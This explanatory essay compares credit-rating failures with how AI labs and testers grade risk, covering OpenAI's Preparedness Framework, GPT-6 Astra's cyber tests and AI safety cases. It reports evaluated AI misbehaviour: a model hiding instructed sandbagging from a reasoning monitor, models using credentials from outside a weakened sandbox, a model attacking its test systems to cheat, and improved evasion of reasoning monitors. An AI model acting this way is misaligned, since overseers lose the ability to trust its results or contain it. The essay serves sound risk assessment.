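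Shopping for the most favourable rating can inflate grades even if every agency is honest. If three agencies make independent errors of the same typical size, the highest of their ratings is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high. The same is true of the highest score among three equally good AI variants. Banks also had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they could adjust a deal until it just qualified for the grade they wanted.

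The agencies had a lot to lose by refusing. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the three largest agencies' combined annual revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex securities.

In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) used data from one of the three agencies on 916 CDOs to compare the share of each CDO that the agency rated AAA with the share its main model would have rated AAA. The agency's share was often larger. In the 2009 draft, the agency's adjustments to the model's AAA share averaged 12.1 percentage points, and 84% of them were upward.

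The agency made its largest adjustments to the CDOs with the lowest model results. In the bottom fifth, the model rated 42.6% of the value AAA and the agency added 26.8 percentage points, for a total of 69.4%. The agency added almost nothing in the top fifth, where the total was 85.3%. A buyer comparing the finished products would have seen much less variation than there was in the model's results.

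Griffin and Tang could not explain these adjustments by the manager's experience or by protections such as insurance, and the CDOs with the largest adjustments had worse downgrades later. An analyst can reasonably adjust a model's result to account for information the model lacks, but if these adjustments had done that, those CDOs should have done no worse than the others. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA tranches met only the agency's own default standard for AA.

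In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (2011), Griffin and Tang compared two departments of the same agency. One rated new deals, while the other monitored old ones and had different financial incentives. The first made more favourable assumptions, and the CDOs for which it did so were more likely to be downgraded, so the monitoring staff had apparently judged the risks better. This gap is hard to explain by a mistake about house prices that everyone shared.

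### Whether more agencies help

Politicians have often proposed more competition as a remedy. Becker and Milbourn tested the idea on corporate bonds, using Fitch's growth as the experiment. In a typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its share grew much faster in some industries than in others.

Ratings from Moody's and S&P were higher, less closely related to bond yields, and worse at predicting default where Fitch had a larger market share. In one test, companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

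Accounting figures predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, so the pattern probably didn't arise because default was harder to predict there. Ratings shopping isn't a likely explanation either, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all public US corporate bonds whether or not the company pays. Becker and Milbourn think that competition reduced agencies' future profits and so made a good reputation less valuable. They also cite a study of insurance companies' ratings in which quality improved when S&P entered a market that had only one agency, so adding a rater doesn't always make ratings worse.

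*Rating Shopping or Catering?* finds that AAA CDO tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, although investors had paid extra for the second rating. If issuers had only shopped for ratings, the tranches with one rating would have been riskier, since the other agency may have refused to give them AAA. But agencies also raised their ratings when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient, so the second rating was less independent than it looked.

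The same could happen to RiskRubric's confidence index if its testing firms compete for the same vendors and can see one another's results.

### Reforms and private ratings

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 increased oversight of the rating agencies and told federal regulators to remove ratings from many of their rules. It did little about the agencies' central conflict of interest, because borrowers still pay for their own ratings, according to Insurance Journal (2011). The Senate investigators wanted the SEC to rank agencies by the accuracy of their ratings. This would reward accuracy directly, but a ranking takes years to become meaningful when the bonds last for ten or twenty.

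Removing ratings from rules is also difficult, because regulators need some other measure of risk to replace them. American insurers are regulated mainly by the states, whose capital rules still use ratings heavily. In 2025 and 2026 this has caused concern about private credit, meaning loans made outside banks and public bond markets. Insurers have bought a lot of these loans, which often have private ratings that only the parties to the deal and the regulators can see.

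The incentives resemble those of 2006. A higher grade lets the insurer buying the loan hold less capital, so the insurer and the borrower both gain from it, and critics worry that smaller agencies win business by giving generous grades. Private ratings are harder to check than the old CDO ratings because outsiders can't compare the grades with later defaults. The grades may still be right, and many of the loans may be sound, but private ratings lack the public record that is the main evidence in favour of ratings.

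### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

Some causes of the 2008 failure are already present in agent testing. Vendors usually pay for the test, as borrowers pay for their ratings, and can choose the tester. A minimum score for release or purchase gives vendors the same reason borrowers had to aim just above the cutoff. Attacks that transfer between agents also show that products from different companies can fail together if they run on related models.

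The two-bond calculation also applies to an agent with two safeguards. Suppose a filter and a human reviewer each miss 10% of dangerous actions. A vendor who multiplies the two rates will claim that only 1% get through. But if the actions that fool the filter also look harmless to the reviewer, the share could be as high as 10%. A company can measure the combined rate by testing both safeguards together, whereas nobody could run such a test for a nationwide fall in house prices. So an executive who hears that an agent has several safeguards should ask whether anyone has tested them together.

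Another advantage agent testers have over rating agencies is that they can run the same attack thousands of times in an afternoon. A rating agency can't make a company default to test a rating. It has to wait for defaults, which is part of the reason inaccurate CDO ratings lasted so long.

But the agency eventually learns whether its corporate grades were right, and testers of agents mostly don't. There is no long public record linking agents' grades to the harm they later caused. A bond also keeps the same terms until it matures, while an agent may get a new model or a new tool within weeks of its test. Attackers also adapt, so last year's incidents may be a poor guide to next year's.

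Even with good incident reporting, checking a grade would require data on many agents. Suppose that 1% of agents graded A and 2% of those graded B have a serious incident in a year. With 1,000 agents in each group, about 10 A agents and 20 B agents would have one, and a standard statistical test would miss a difference of that size about half the time. This assumes that incidents are independent, companies report all of them, and nobody changes the agents during the year.

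## One-word risk levels at OpenAI and Anthropic

Like rating agencies, the companies that develop the most capable AI models grade risk, often in a single word. But most of the disasters these words refer to haven't happened, so the meaning of each word depends on the company's written definition. OpenAI published its first definitions in December 2023 and has since changed them.

### The 2023 scorecard

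OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, help with weapons of mass destruction, and autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act and sustain itself without people. In each category, OpenAI would rate a model Low, Medium, High or Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), OpenAI would rate each model twice per category, once before adding safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, and once after.

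The overall level was the highest level in any category. The level after mitigation determined what OpenAI could do next:

| Level after mitigation | Release the model? | Develop it further? |
|---|---|---|
| Low or Medium | Yes | Yes |
| High | No | Yes |
| Critical | No | No |

If a model was rated High or Critical before mitigation, OpenAI had to protect it against theft accordingly, presumably because a thief could remove the safeguards.

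*OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, states the highest-category rule correctly but gets the release rule wrong. It reports that OpenAI wouldn't release a model rated High or Critical before mitigation, or Medium or higher after it. In fact, the pre-mitigation rating didn't block release, and a model rated Medium after mitigation could be released. If a publication for AI specialists could misread the scheme, an executive who saw only the one-word rating probably had little idea which decision it led to.

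### GPT-4o and the highest-category rule

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) shows how one category could set the overall level. GPT-4o got a Low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, and a Medium for persuasion, so it was Medium overall. The persuasion result was borderline, and the model's voice mode got a Low for persuasion. In tests on political opinions, the model's text was no more persuasive overall than material by professional writers, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons.

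OpenAI rated GPT-4o a "Medium" risk because a few of its articles and chatbot conversations changed people's minds slightly more than the human versions did. Someone who heard only the rating might have thought the model was moderately good at hacking.

Averaging the ratings would have avoided that impression but created a worse problem. If Low counts as 1 and Critical as 4, GPT-4o averages 1.25. A model with three Lows and a Critical averages 1.75, which rounds to Medium, so OpenAI could have released it. Under the highest-category rule, OpenAI would have had to stop developing it. That rule makes more sense, because a Low rating for persuasion doesn't reduce the danger from a model that helps people build weapons.

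Under this rule, a higher overall level carries less information about the individual categories. Four categories with four possible levels give 4^4 = 256 possible scorecards, of which one is Low overall, 15 are Medium, 65 are High and 175 are Critical. A reader who sees Low knows the level of every category, while one who sees Critical knows only that at least one category is Critical. If GPT-4o's successor had risen from Low to Medium in all three of the other categories, its overall level would still have been Medium.

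### What OpenAI dropped in 2025

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It keeps only the High and Critical levels, because these trigger safeguards. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and while it is developing one at the Critical level. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

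OpenAI no longer treats persuasion as a tracked category because it decided that persuasion didn't fit its five criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the danger from a tracked capability now has to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reasoning "entirely unpersuasive". He accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but doesn't think that relieves OpenAI of responsibility. The framework's first version had defined Critical persuasion as the ability to get almost anyone to act against their own interests. He also asked o3, one of OpenAI's own models, and its answer recommended bringing persuasion back at least as a research category.

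Under the new rules, GPT-4o would have no risk level, although it would be just as persuasive as before. Its persuasion result, the only one that made it Medium, no longer counts, and its other results were too low to receive a level.

OpenAI also stopped giving models a second rating for the risk that remains after mitigation. It now states what a model can do, then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review, considers the new structure more sensible and welcomes the framework's attention to models that misbehave inside the company. But it objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that they work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

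### A Critical model on general release

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severities in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for a forthcoming model called Astra. It confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. "Critical" now describes what the model can do with the right tools and access, before considering the safeguards that customers encounter. The rating therefore doesn't by itself mean that the release broke OpenAI's rules, although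 someone who remembered the 2023 table might think so. The 2023 rules would also have allowed the release if the safeguards had lowered the rating to Medium, but the public would then have seen both ratings.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model had remembered some of them from its training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also successfully attacked a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

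Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, reached a more limited conclusion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both of OpenAI's conditions require success against hardened systems. Both findings can be right if "hardened" and "fully hardened" mean different things, but then the rating depends on a word that the two teams may use differently.

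Irregular's results also show that the improvement was uneven. Astra's average success rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws. It scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That last result would matter to a company that relies on its security team to spot intruders.

Because of the rating, OpenAI encrypted stored copies of the model, monitored all internal use that involved tools, delayed parts of the release, and limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to approved users. It also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were probably designed to beat earlier models, which would make Astra look better by comparison. The 91.5% figure covers only the model's own refusals, not OpenAI's additional filters.

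For a company that uses Astra as an agent, "Critical" could mislead in the opposite direction, because it doesn't measure how easily an outsider can hijack the agent. In OpenAI's internal tests, attacks that hid instructions in outside content succeeded 0.21% of the time, down from 3.77%. But a hijacked Astra could presumably do more damage, so the company needs to know both the risk level and the attack success rate.

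### Zero Energy

The strongest outside evidence for the rating came three months after the release, in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It reports on the institute's hardest cyber range so far. A cyber range is a simulated network that a model has to attack on its own, planning the steps and recovering from mistakes. This one imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI had planted weaknesses in earlier ranges for models to find, but it planted none in this one.

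Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five hours in the headline refer to the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The typical run took almost three times as long.

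Both Astra models are rated Critical, but the newer one needed about a third of the time and 39% of the money that the older one did. Critical is the top level, so the rating can't change however much faster and cheaper later models become.

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating because the models met the second of the two conditions by carrying out a new attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal. Twelve successes in twelve independent runs put the true success rate on this network above about 78%, with 95% confidence. Because all twelve runs attacked the same network, they show that the model can reliably break into Zero Energy but provide much less evidence about how many real companies it could break into.

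Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the conditions of the test in detail. Here is how each would probably affect a real attack:

| Condition in the test | A real attack would probably be |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Harder for ordinary customers |
| No security team was watching or responding | Harder |
| A setup error gave the models extra access at the start | Harder |
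| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | Harder or easier, since there was less to get through but also fewer ways in |
| AISI may not have got the best out of the models | Easier for an attacker who put in more effort |

The setup error matters because it effectively gave the models an intruder's foothold from the start, although they had no login details. In the next version, AISI plans to test breaking in separately from moving around. It also regards the results as a lower bound on what these models can do.

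An executive who hears only "Critical" could easily overestimate the result and think that any customer can now break into their company for $168, which the test doesn't show, or underestimate it and dismiss it as a laboratory exercise. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the design of the range, took neither view and told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

### The two quieter ratings

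OpenAI's other ratings for GPT-6 Astra, High in biology and chemistry and below High in self-improvement, got less attention. The second framework doesn't require an overall level, but readers tend to remember the worst rating and treat it as one.

The High rating rests partly on four tests of whether a model could help a novice in the laboratory. OpenAI compares the scores with thresholds based mostly on how well experts did:

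| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes two of the thresholds on its raw scores and three when OpenAI counts refusals as successes. OpenAI makes this adjustment because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. The choice is cautious, but it seems right to me only if readers also see the raw scores. Otherwise, a model trained to refuse more reliably would appear to have gained dangerous knowledge.

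None of the four tests for the Critical level in biology crossed its threshold. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary. It set three of them through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The closest result was 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.529.

All such ratings assume that the model tried its best. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught it on fewer than 11% of the affected questions, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that Astra can hide deliberate underperformance when told to, but not that it tends to do so unprompted. If a future model did, OpenAI thinks it probably couldn't detect this reliably, and a "below High" rating might mean only that the model had held back.

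### Anthropic's "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. That rating concerns what the model is likely to do, whereas OpenAI's Critical rating concerns what a model is able to do. The same model could receive both ratings, so "Critical" beside one company's model and "low" beside the other's does not show that the first is far more dangerous. Astra itself did well on a test of conduct in which OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

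Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes some of the evidence behind Anthropic's one-word risk level. Anthropic deliberately weakened the barriers of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model, and ran Mythos 5.2 inside it. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

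The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance in a test of any reasonable size. But Anthropic would have needed about 120,000 independent scenarios per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between 3.1% and 3.3%. On this test, Mythos 5.2 behaves much better than Mythos 5 and about as well as Opus 5.5.

These rates don't measure how often the model would leave a properly secured sandbox, where it would have fewer chances to do so. Reading a stray file also counts the same as using someone's password to change a live system. A 3.1% rate may be hard to reconcile with a "low" risk level for a company that runs thousands of agents a day, unless its barriers are much stronger than those in the test.

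Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, a caveat that the word "low" doesn't convey.

Anthropic's earlier *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* rated the risk that Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions as very low, but not completely negligible. That rating and the later "low" may cover different kinds of harm, and without probabilities attached to the words, nobody can say how far apart they are. The change in wording therefore doesn't show that the risk has risen.

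### Who decides, and who can object

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends a level and safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, then decides. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the final say on safeguards to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors.

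In both companies, the people who choose the word also answer for the product's success. The ratings can still be honest, and OpenAI's Critical rating was an inconvenient one to give. But Mowshowitz warned in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the framework's first version relied on the company honouring its spirit and not gaming the metrics. He also thought that the Critical thresholds were too high. The second version calls for safeguards during the development of a Critical model, yet OpenAI released Astra less than a month after first announcing that it might be one.

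Outside reviewers can disagree in public, but they can't overrule either company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report and broadly agreed with its conclusion. AISI agreed with OpenAI's Critical rating, and OpenAI says it tightened the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra between AISI's test and the launch.

Reviewers' findings also depend on the access and time they get. When AISI examined whether GPT-6 Astra could evade monitoring, it found that the model had become much better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. But AISI had too little time to finish testing the model as an agent, and it made no claim about how well anyone could monitor the model overall.

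## Safety cases as a way to report risk

A risk level such as "Critical" or "low" leaves out the reasoning behind it. A safety case sets out that reasoning as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. According to the security company NCC Group (2024), a safety case serves to build confidence among the people who rely on a system and to record what its makers understood about it.

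The UK turned to safety cases because fixed rules hadn't made workplaces safe. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reports that a government committee observed in the 1970s that rules prescribing particular precautions encouraged companies to comply without thinking. The rules were also often out of date by the time they took effect. The UK therefore required operators to assess their own risks and justify their precautions. Safety cases have since spread to oil platforms, railways, military equipment, cars and some medical devices.

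### A safety case for a refund agent

Suppose an online shop wants to let an AI agent issue refunds of up to $200 without asking a person. Here is a small safety case for it, with invented figures:

| Part | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | In its first three months, the agent will pay fraudsters less than $50,000 | The sub-claims below |
| Context | Customer chat, refunds up to $200, the current model and tools | – |
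| Sub-claim 1 | Fraudsters will make at most 3,000 attempts | The shop has never had more than 2,400 in three months |
| Sub-claim 2 | At most 5% of attempts will succeed | 35 of 1,000 red-team attacks succeeded |
| Sub-claim 3 | Each success will cost at most $200 | The payment system refused all 500 test refunds above $200 |
| Argument | 3,000 × 5% × $200 = $30,000, which is less than $50,000 | – |
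| Assumption | The payment system refunds each order only once | None |
| Doubt | Fraudsters may share an attack that works | – |

The argument is the step from the evidence to the claim, which here is a multiplication. The context limits the claim, so a new model or a higher refund limit would require a new safety case. An assumption is something the argument relies on without proof, and a doubt is a known reason why the claim might be false.

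An executive can use the table to see how much doubt about the number of attempts matters. If the other figures hold, the loss reaches $50,000 only when fraudsters make 5,000 attempts. If a working attack spread online and attempts rose to 10,000, the loss would be $100,000.

Now suppose that an update to the payment system lets it refund the same order several times, as long as each refund is $200 or less. A fraudster who has fooled the agent once can then ask again. If each successful fraudster gets ten refunds, the loss is

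3,000 × 5% × $2,000 = $300,000

This is six times the limit in the claim, but the measured attack success rate is still 3.5%, because the testers counted an attack as a success at the first wrongful refund. The payment system still blocks any single refund above $200, so that test result is still correct and only the assumption has failed. Someone with the safety case can trace the failure to sub-claim 3 and see that it could be repaired by restoring the old rule or by making the agent ask a person before a second refund. An executive who has only the 3.5% has no reason to think anything has changed.

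This works only if somebody wrote the assumption down and the people who maintain the payment system know it matters. The shop could easily have left it out as too obvious to mention.

### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane, Nimrod XV230. On September 2, 2006, it had just refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan when the crew got warnings of fire and smoke. Six minutes later it exploded, killing all 14 people on board. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) explains that fuel had met a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

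The danger came from design changes made between about 1969 and 1989, and the safety case was the best chance to find it. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence project team did the third, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. It ended about 18 months before the explosion.

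The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who later became a judge, to investigate, and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) in October 2009. His findings, which *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* summarises, are harsh about all three organisations:

- BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot pipe, number H73, was both. At the handover meetings, the company deliberately didn't disclose how much was unfinished.
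- The project team didn't read the reports carefully and signed off the work. It later classified H73 as "Tolerable".
- QinetiQ's representatives signed off the work without having read any of the BAE Systems reports.

Haddon-Cave traces much of this to complacency. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. That record was weak evidence of safety, because the fleet was ageing and the air force had been using it more heavily since the late 1990s.

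A single score might have helped here. If the first page had shown that 40% of the hazards were still open, the project team could hardly have accepted the work as complete. Instead, the label "Tolerable" made an uninvestigated fire risk look as if it had been assessed and accepted.

Haddon-Cave (2017) adds in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the handover took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon, and that very few people at the Nimrod's home base knew the safety case existed. He criticises military safety cases in general for their length and obscure language, and for giving trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. An inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard similar complaints.

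He still called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and recommended that the military keep them. He wanted them to be shorter, written in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and renamed "Risk Cases", because their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. The Military Aviation Authority kept the old name. Its manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, now has a chapter on common pitfalls that uses the Nimrod as an example.

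### Does arguing for safety create bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem goes beyond careless work. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists her objections, including confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's existing beliefs. An engineer whose job is to show that a plane is safe will collect reasons to think it is. Leveson has also suggested that regulators who read the argument adopt its author's mindset instead of looking for flaws.

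Practitioners debated this on a safety engineering mailing list in 2014. Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked in the thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* why, if the bias is such a big problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft don't suffer badly from it. Another message, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, describes companies that present the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and assessors who approach it in the same way. These replies make it less likely that the bias is unique to safety cases, but they rest on personal experience, and assessors may not notice their own bias.

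Other practitioners concede more. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins say some objections rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry. They add that people could question whether any safety activity works and is worth the cost. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research showing that writing a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

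A test result such as 35 successful attacks out of 1,000 is harder to interpret in a biased way than several pages of argument. But a tester who expects the agent to pass may choose easy attacks, which would bias the result too.

### Putting a number on an argument

Readers of a safety case may still wonder how strongly to believe it, so researchers have proposed formulas for calculating confidence. An analyst typically assigns a degree of belief to each piece of evidence, and the formula combines these into a degree of belief in the main claim.

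Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, examined twelve such methods in a study published in a journal in 2017. Most of the methods' proposers had offered only an example in which the formula gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced these examples where they could, then changed them to see whether the answers stayed plausible. For nine of the twelve methods, they found a case in which the answer made no sense. They couldn't test the other three this way because they had no suitable example to adapt.

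One method gave these results for a system with 21 hazards:

| Version of the example | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| Good evidence for every hazard | 0.801 |
| Almost worthless evidence for one hazard | 0.765 |
| The same, but with 19 of the other hazards described as one | 0.079 |

The first change lowers the confidence by only 0.036, about as much as if each hazard counted for one twenty-first of the total. Yet a single neglected hazard can destroy an aircraft, as H73 did. The second and third rows have the same system and evidence and differ only in how the hazard list is worded, but the method accepts the system in the second row and rejects it in the third.

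With another method, doubts about whether the list of hazards was complete barely changed the result. Lowering the analyst's confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced the calculated confidence in the system's safety only from 90% to 86%.

A third method rated the frequency and severity of failures separately, then combined the ratings. Graydon and Holloway invented two systems with the same lists of frequencies and severities. In one, the worst failures were the rarest, while in the other they were the most common. By the usual calculation of frequency times severity, the second system is about a million times as risky as the first, but the method gave both the same result.

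Graydon and Holloway looked for cases that would break the methods. A method that fails on extreme cases might still work well on ordinary ones, but its proposers would need to show this, and there was little evidence. The most relevant experiment used the judgements of 31 master's students both to set up the method and to test it. Until there is better evidence, a calculated confidence could be worse than an equally uncertain verbal description, because readers may trust the number more.

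### Recording doubts in Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) asks people writing a safety case to search for defeaters, which are specific reasons why part of the argument might be wrong. Reviewers can also write a countercase, which argues for the opposite conclusion. Both practices are meant to counter confirmation bias by making it someone's job to find flaws.

In the refund example, "the payment system might refund an order twice" is a defeater for sub-claim 3, so the shop has to investigate it. If a test shows that second refunds are impossible, the shop records the result and the sub-claim stands. If they are possible, the shop has to change the system or the argument. Until the shop knows, both sub-claim 3 and the main claim count as unsupported, however good the rest of the evidence is. An open defeater therefore can't be hidden by an average, as the one bad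 hazard among 21 was.

The company may accept doubts that can't be settled as residual doubts, but it has to assess the risk and keep them on record. Under this rule, the Nimrod's claim would have remained unsupported until somebody investigated H73. The rule wouldn't have stopped the project team from calling the hazard "Tolerable" on poor grounds, but a reviewer could at least have asked for the assessment.

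Assurance 2.0 also allows calculated confidence, but only after reviewers have checked the logic. Suppose the main claim requires n things to be true, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. If they are independent, the confidence in the claim is the product

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A more cautious formula, the "sum of doubts", subtracts the doubt about each part from 1:

P ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

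This lower limit holds even if the parts depend on one another. If the shop is 95% sure of each of its three sub-claims and of its assumption, multiplying the four confidences gives 81%, and subtracting the four doubts from 100% gives a lower limit of 80%.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2026) have since introduced a method that takes more account of how an argument's parts depend on one another, and they show that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples don't affect it. That removes one objection but doesn't establish that the resulting numbers predict which systems will fail. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the method only as an additional tool, and still judge a safety case mainly by its logic and by how well it survives challenge.

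### Confidence in AI safety cases

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to AI, using a 2024 template by Goemans and colleagues, some of them at AISI. The template's main claim is that releasing an AI system doesn't pose an unacceptable cyber risk, because the system lacks the ability to cause serious harm. Developers can no longer make this "inability" argument for models like GPT-6 Astra. They have to argue either that safeguards will stop the model from doing harm (a control argument) or that the model won't try to do harm (a trustworthiness argument).

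Even the inability argument needs a backup, because nobody can test in advance for unfamiliar kinds of attack. The template includes a claim that the developer would take the system offline within seven days if a new kind of AI-enabled attack appeared. That allows one day to detect the attack, five to update the safety case and one to shut the system down.

Barrett and colleagues divided this part of the argument into seven elements and gave them illustrative probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9. The product came to about 0.17, and the sum of doubts gave a lower limit of zero. To reach 95% confidence, the developer would need to be about 99.3% sure of each element, since

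0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

Few people could be that sure how quickly a company would notice a kind of attack nobody has seen, and these seven elements are only a small part of the case.

The formulas also give lower scores to more thorough arguments. If a company is 99% sure of every element, an argument with seven elements gets 93% and one with twenty gets 82%, even if the longer one only spells out steps that were implicit in the shorter one. A company that had to report this number would have a reason to leave steps out. Assurance 2.0 lets analysts adjust the result upward for a more careful argument, but the size of the adjustment is a matter of opinion. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the numbers are useful for comparing versions of a case but shouldn't be used to decide whether to release a system.

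They also tried estimating the probabilities with a panel of language models instead of human experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but a reproducible estimate can still be wrong. Graydon and Holloway point out that a method that always reported medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable.

Barrett and colleagues expect more from organised challenges to a safety case, a process they compare to a trial with a defence lawyer and a prosecutor. The team that writes the case attacks its own argument first, followed by colleagues who didn't work on it and then by outsiders. After each round, the team fixes what it can and records the remaining doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch, partly because they weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe.

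### What to show the executive

An executive is unlikely to read a whole safety case. Barrett and colleagues recommend a one-page picture that separately rates the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the agreement among outside experts, and the calculated confidence. In their example the calculated confidence is low, and they expect an executive to ask why. Keeping the ratings separate seems better than combining them, which would let good evidence hide a weak argument.

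They would also define the words in the claim. "Unacceptable risk" could mean, for instance, that the chance of losing more than a stated number of billions of dollars exceeds a stated percentage. Without such a definition, two directors could approve the same claim and mean different things by it.

The evaluator can add a signed judgement, explaining why they find the argument sound, which doubts they explored and what evidence would prove them wrong. The last item may be the most useful to an executive, because it is what the company should watch for after release. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing any such summary on the people who will use it, in trials run by people other than its designers.

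### A safety case for a coding agent

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through a safety case for an AI agent. In the example, a fictional company called RobotCorp makes robots that work alongside people and wants the agent to write some of the code. The safety case deals with scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues its own aims.

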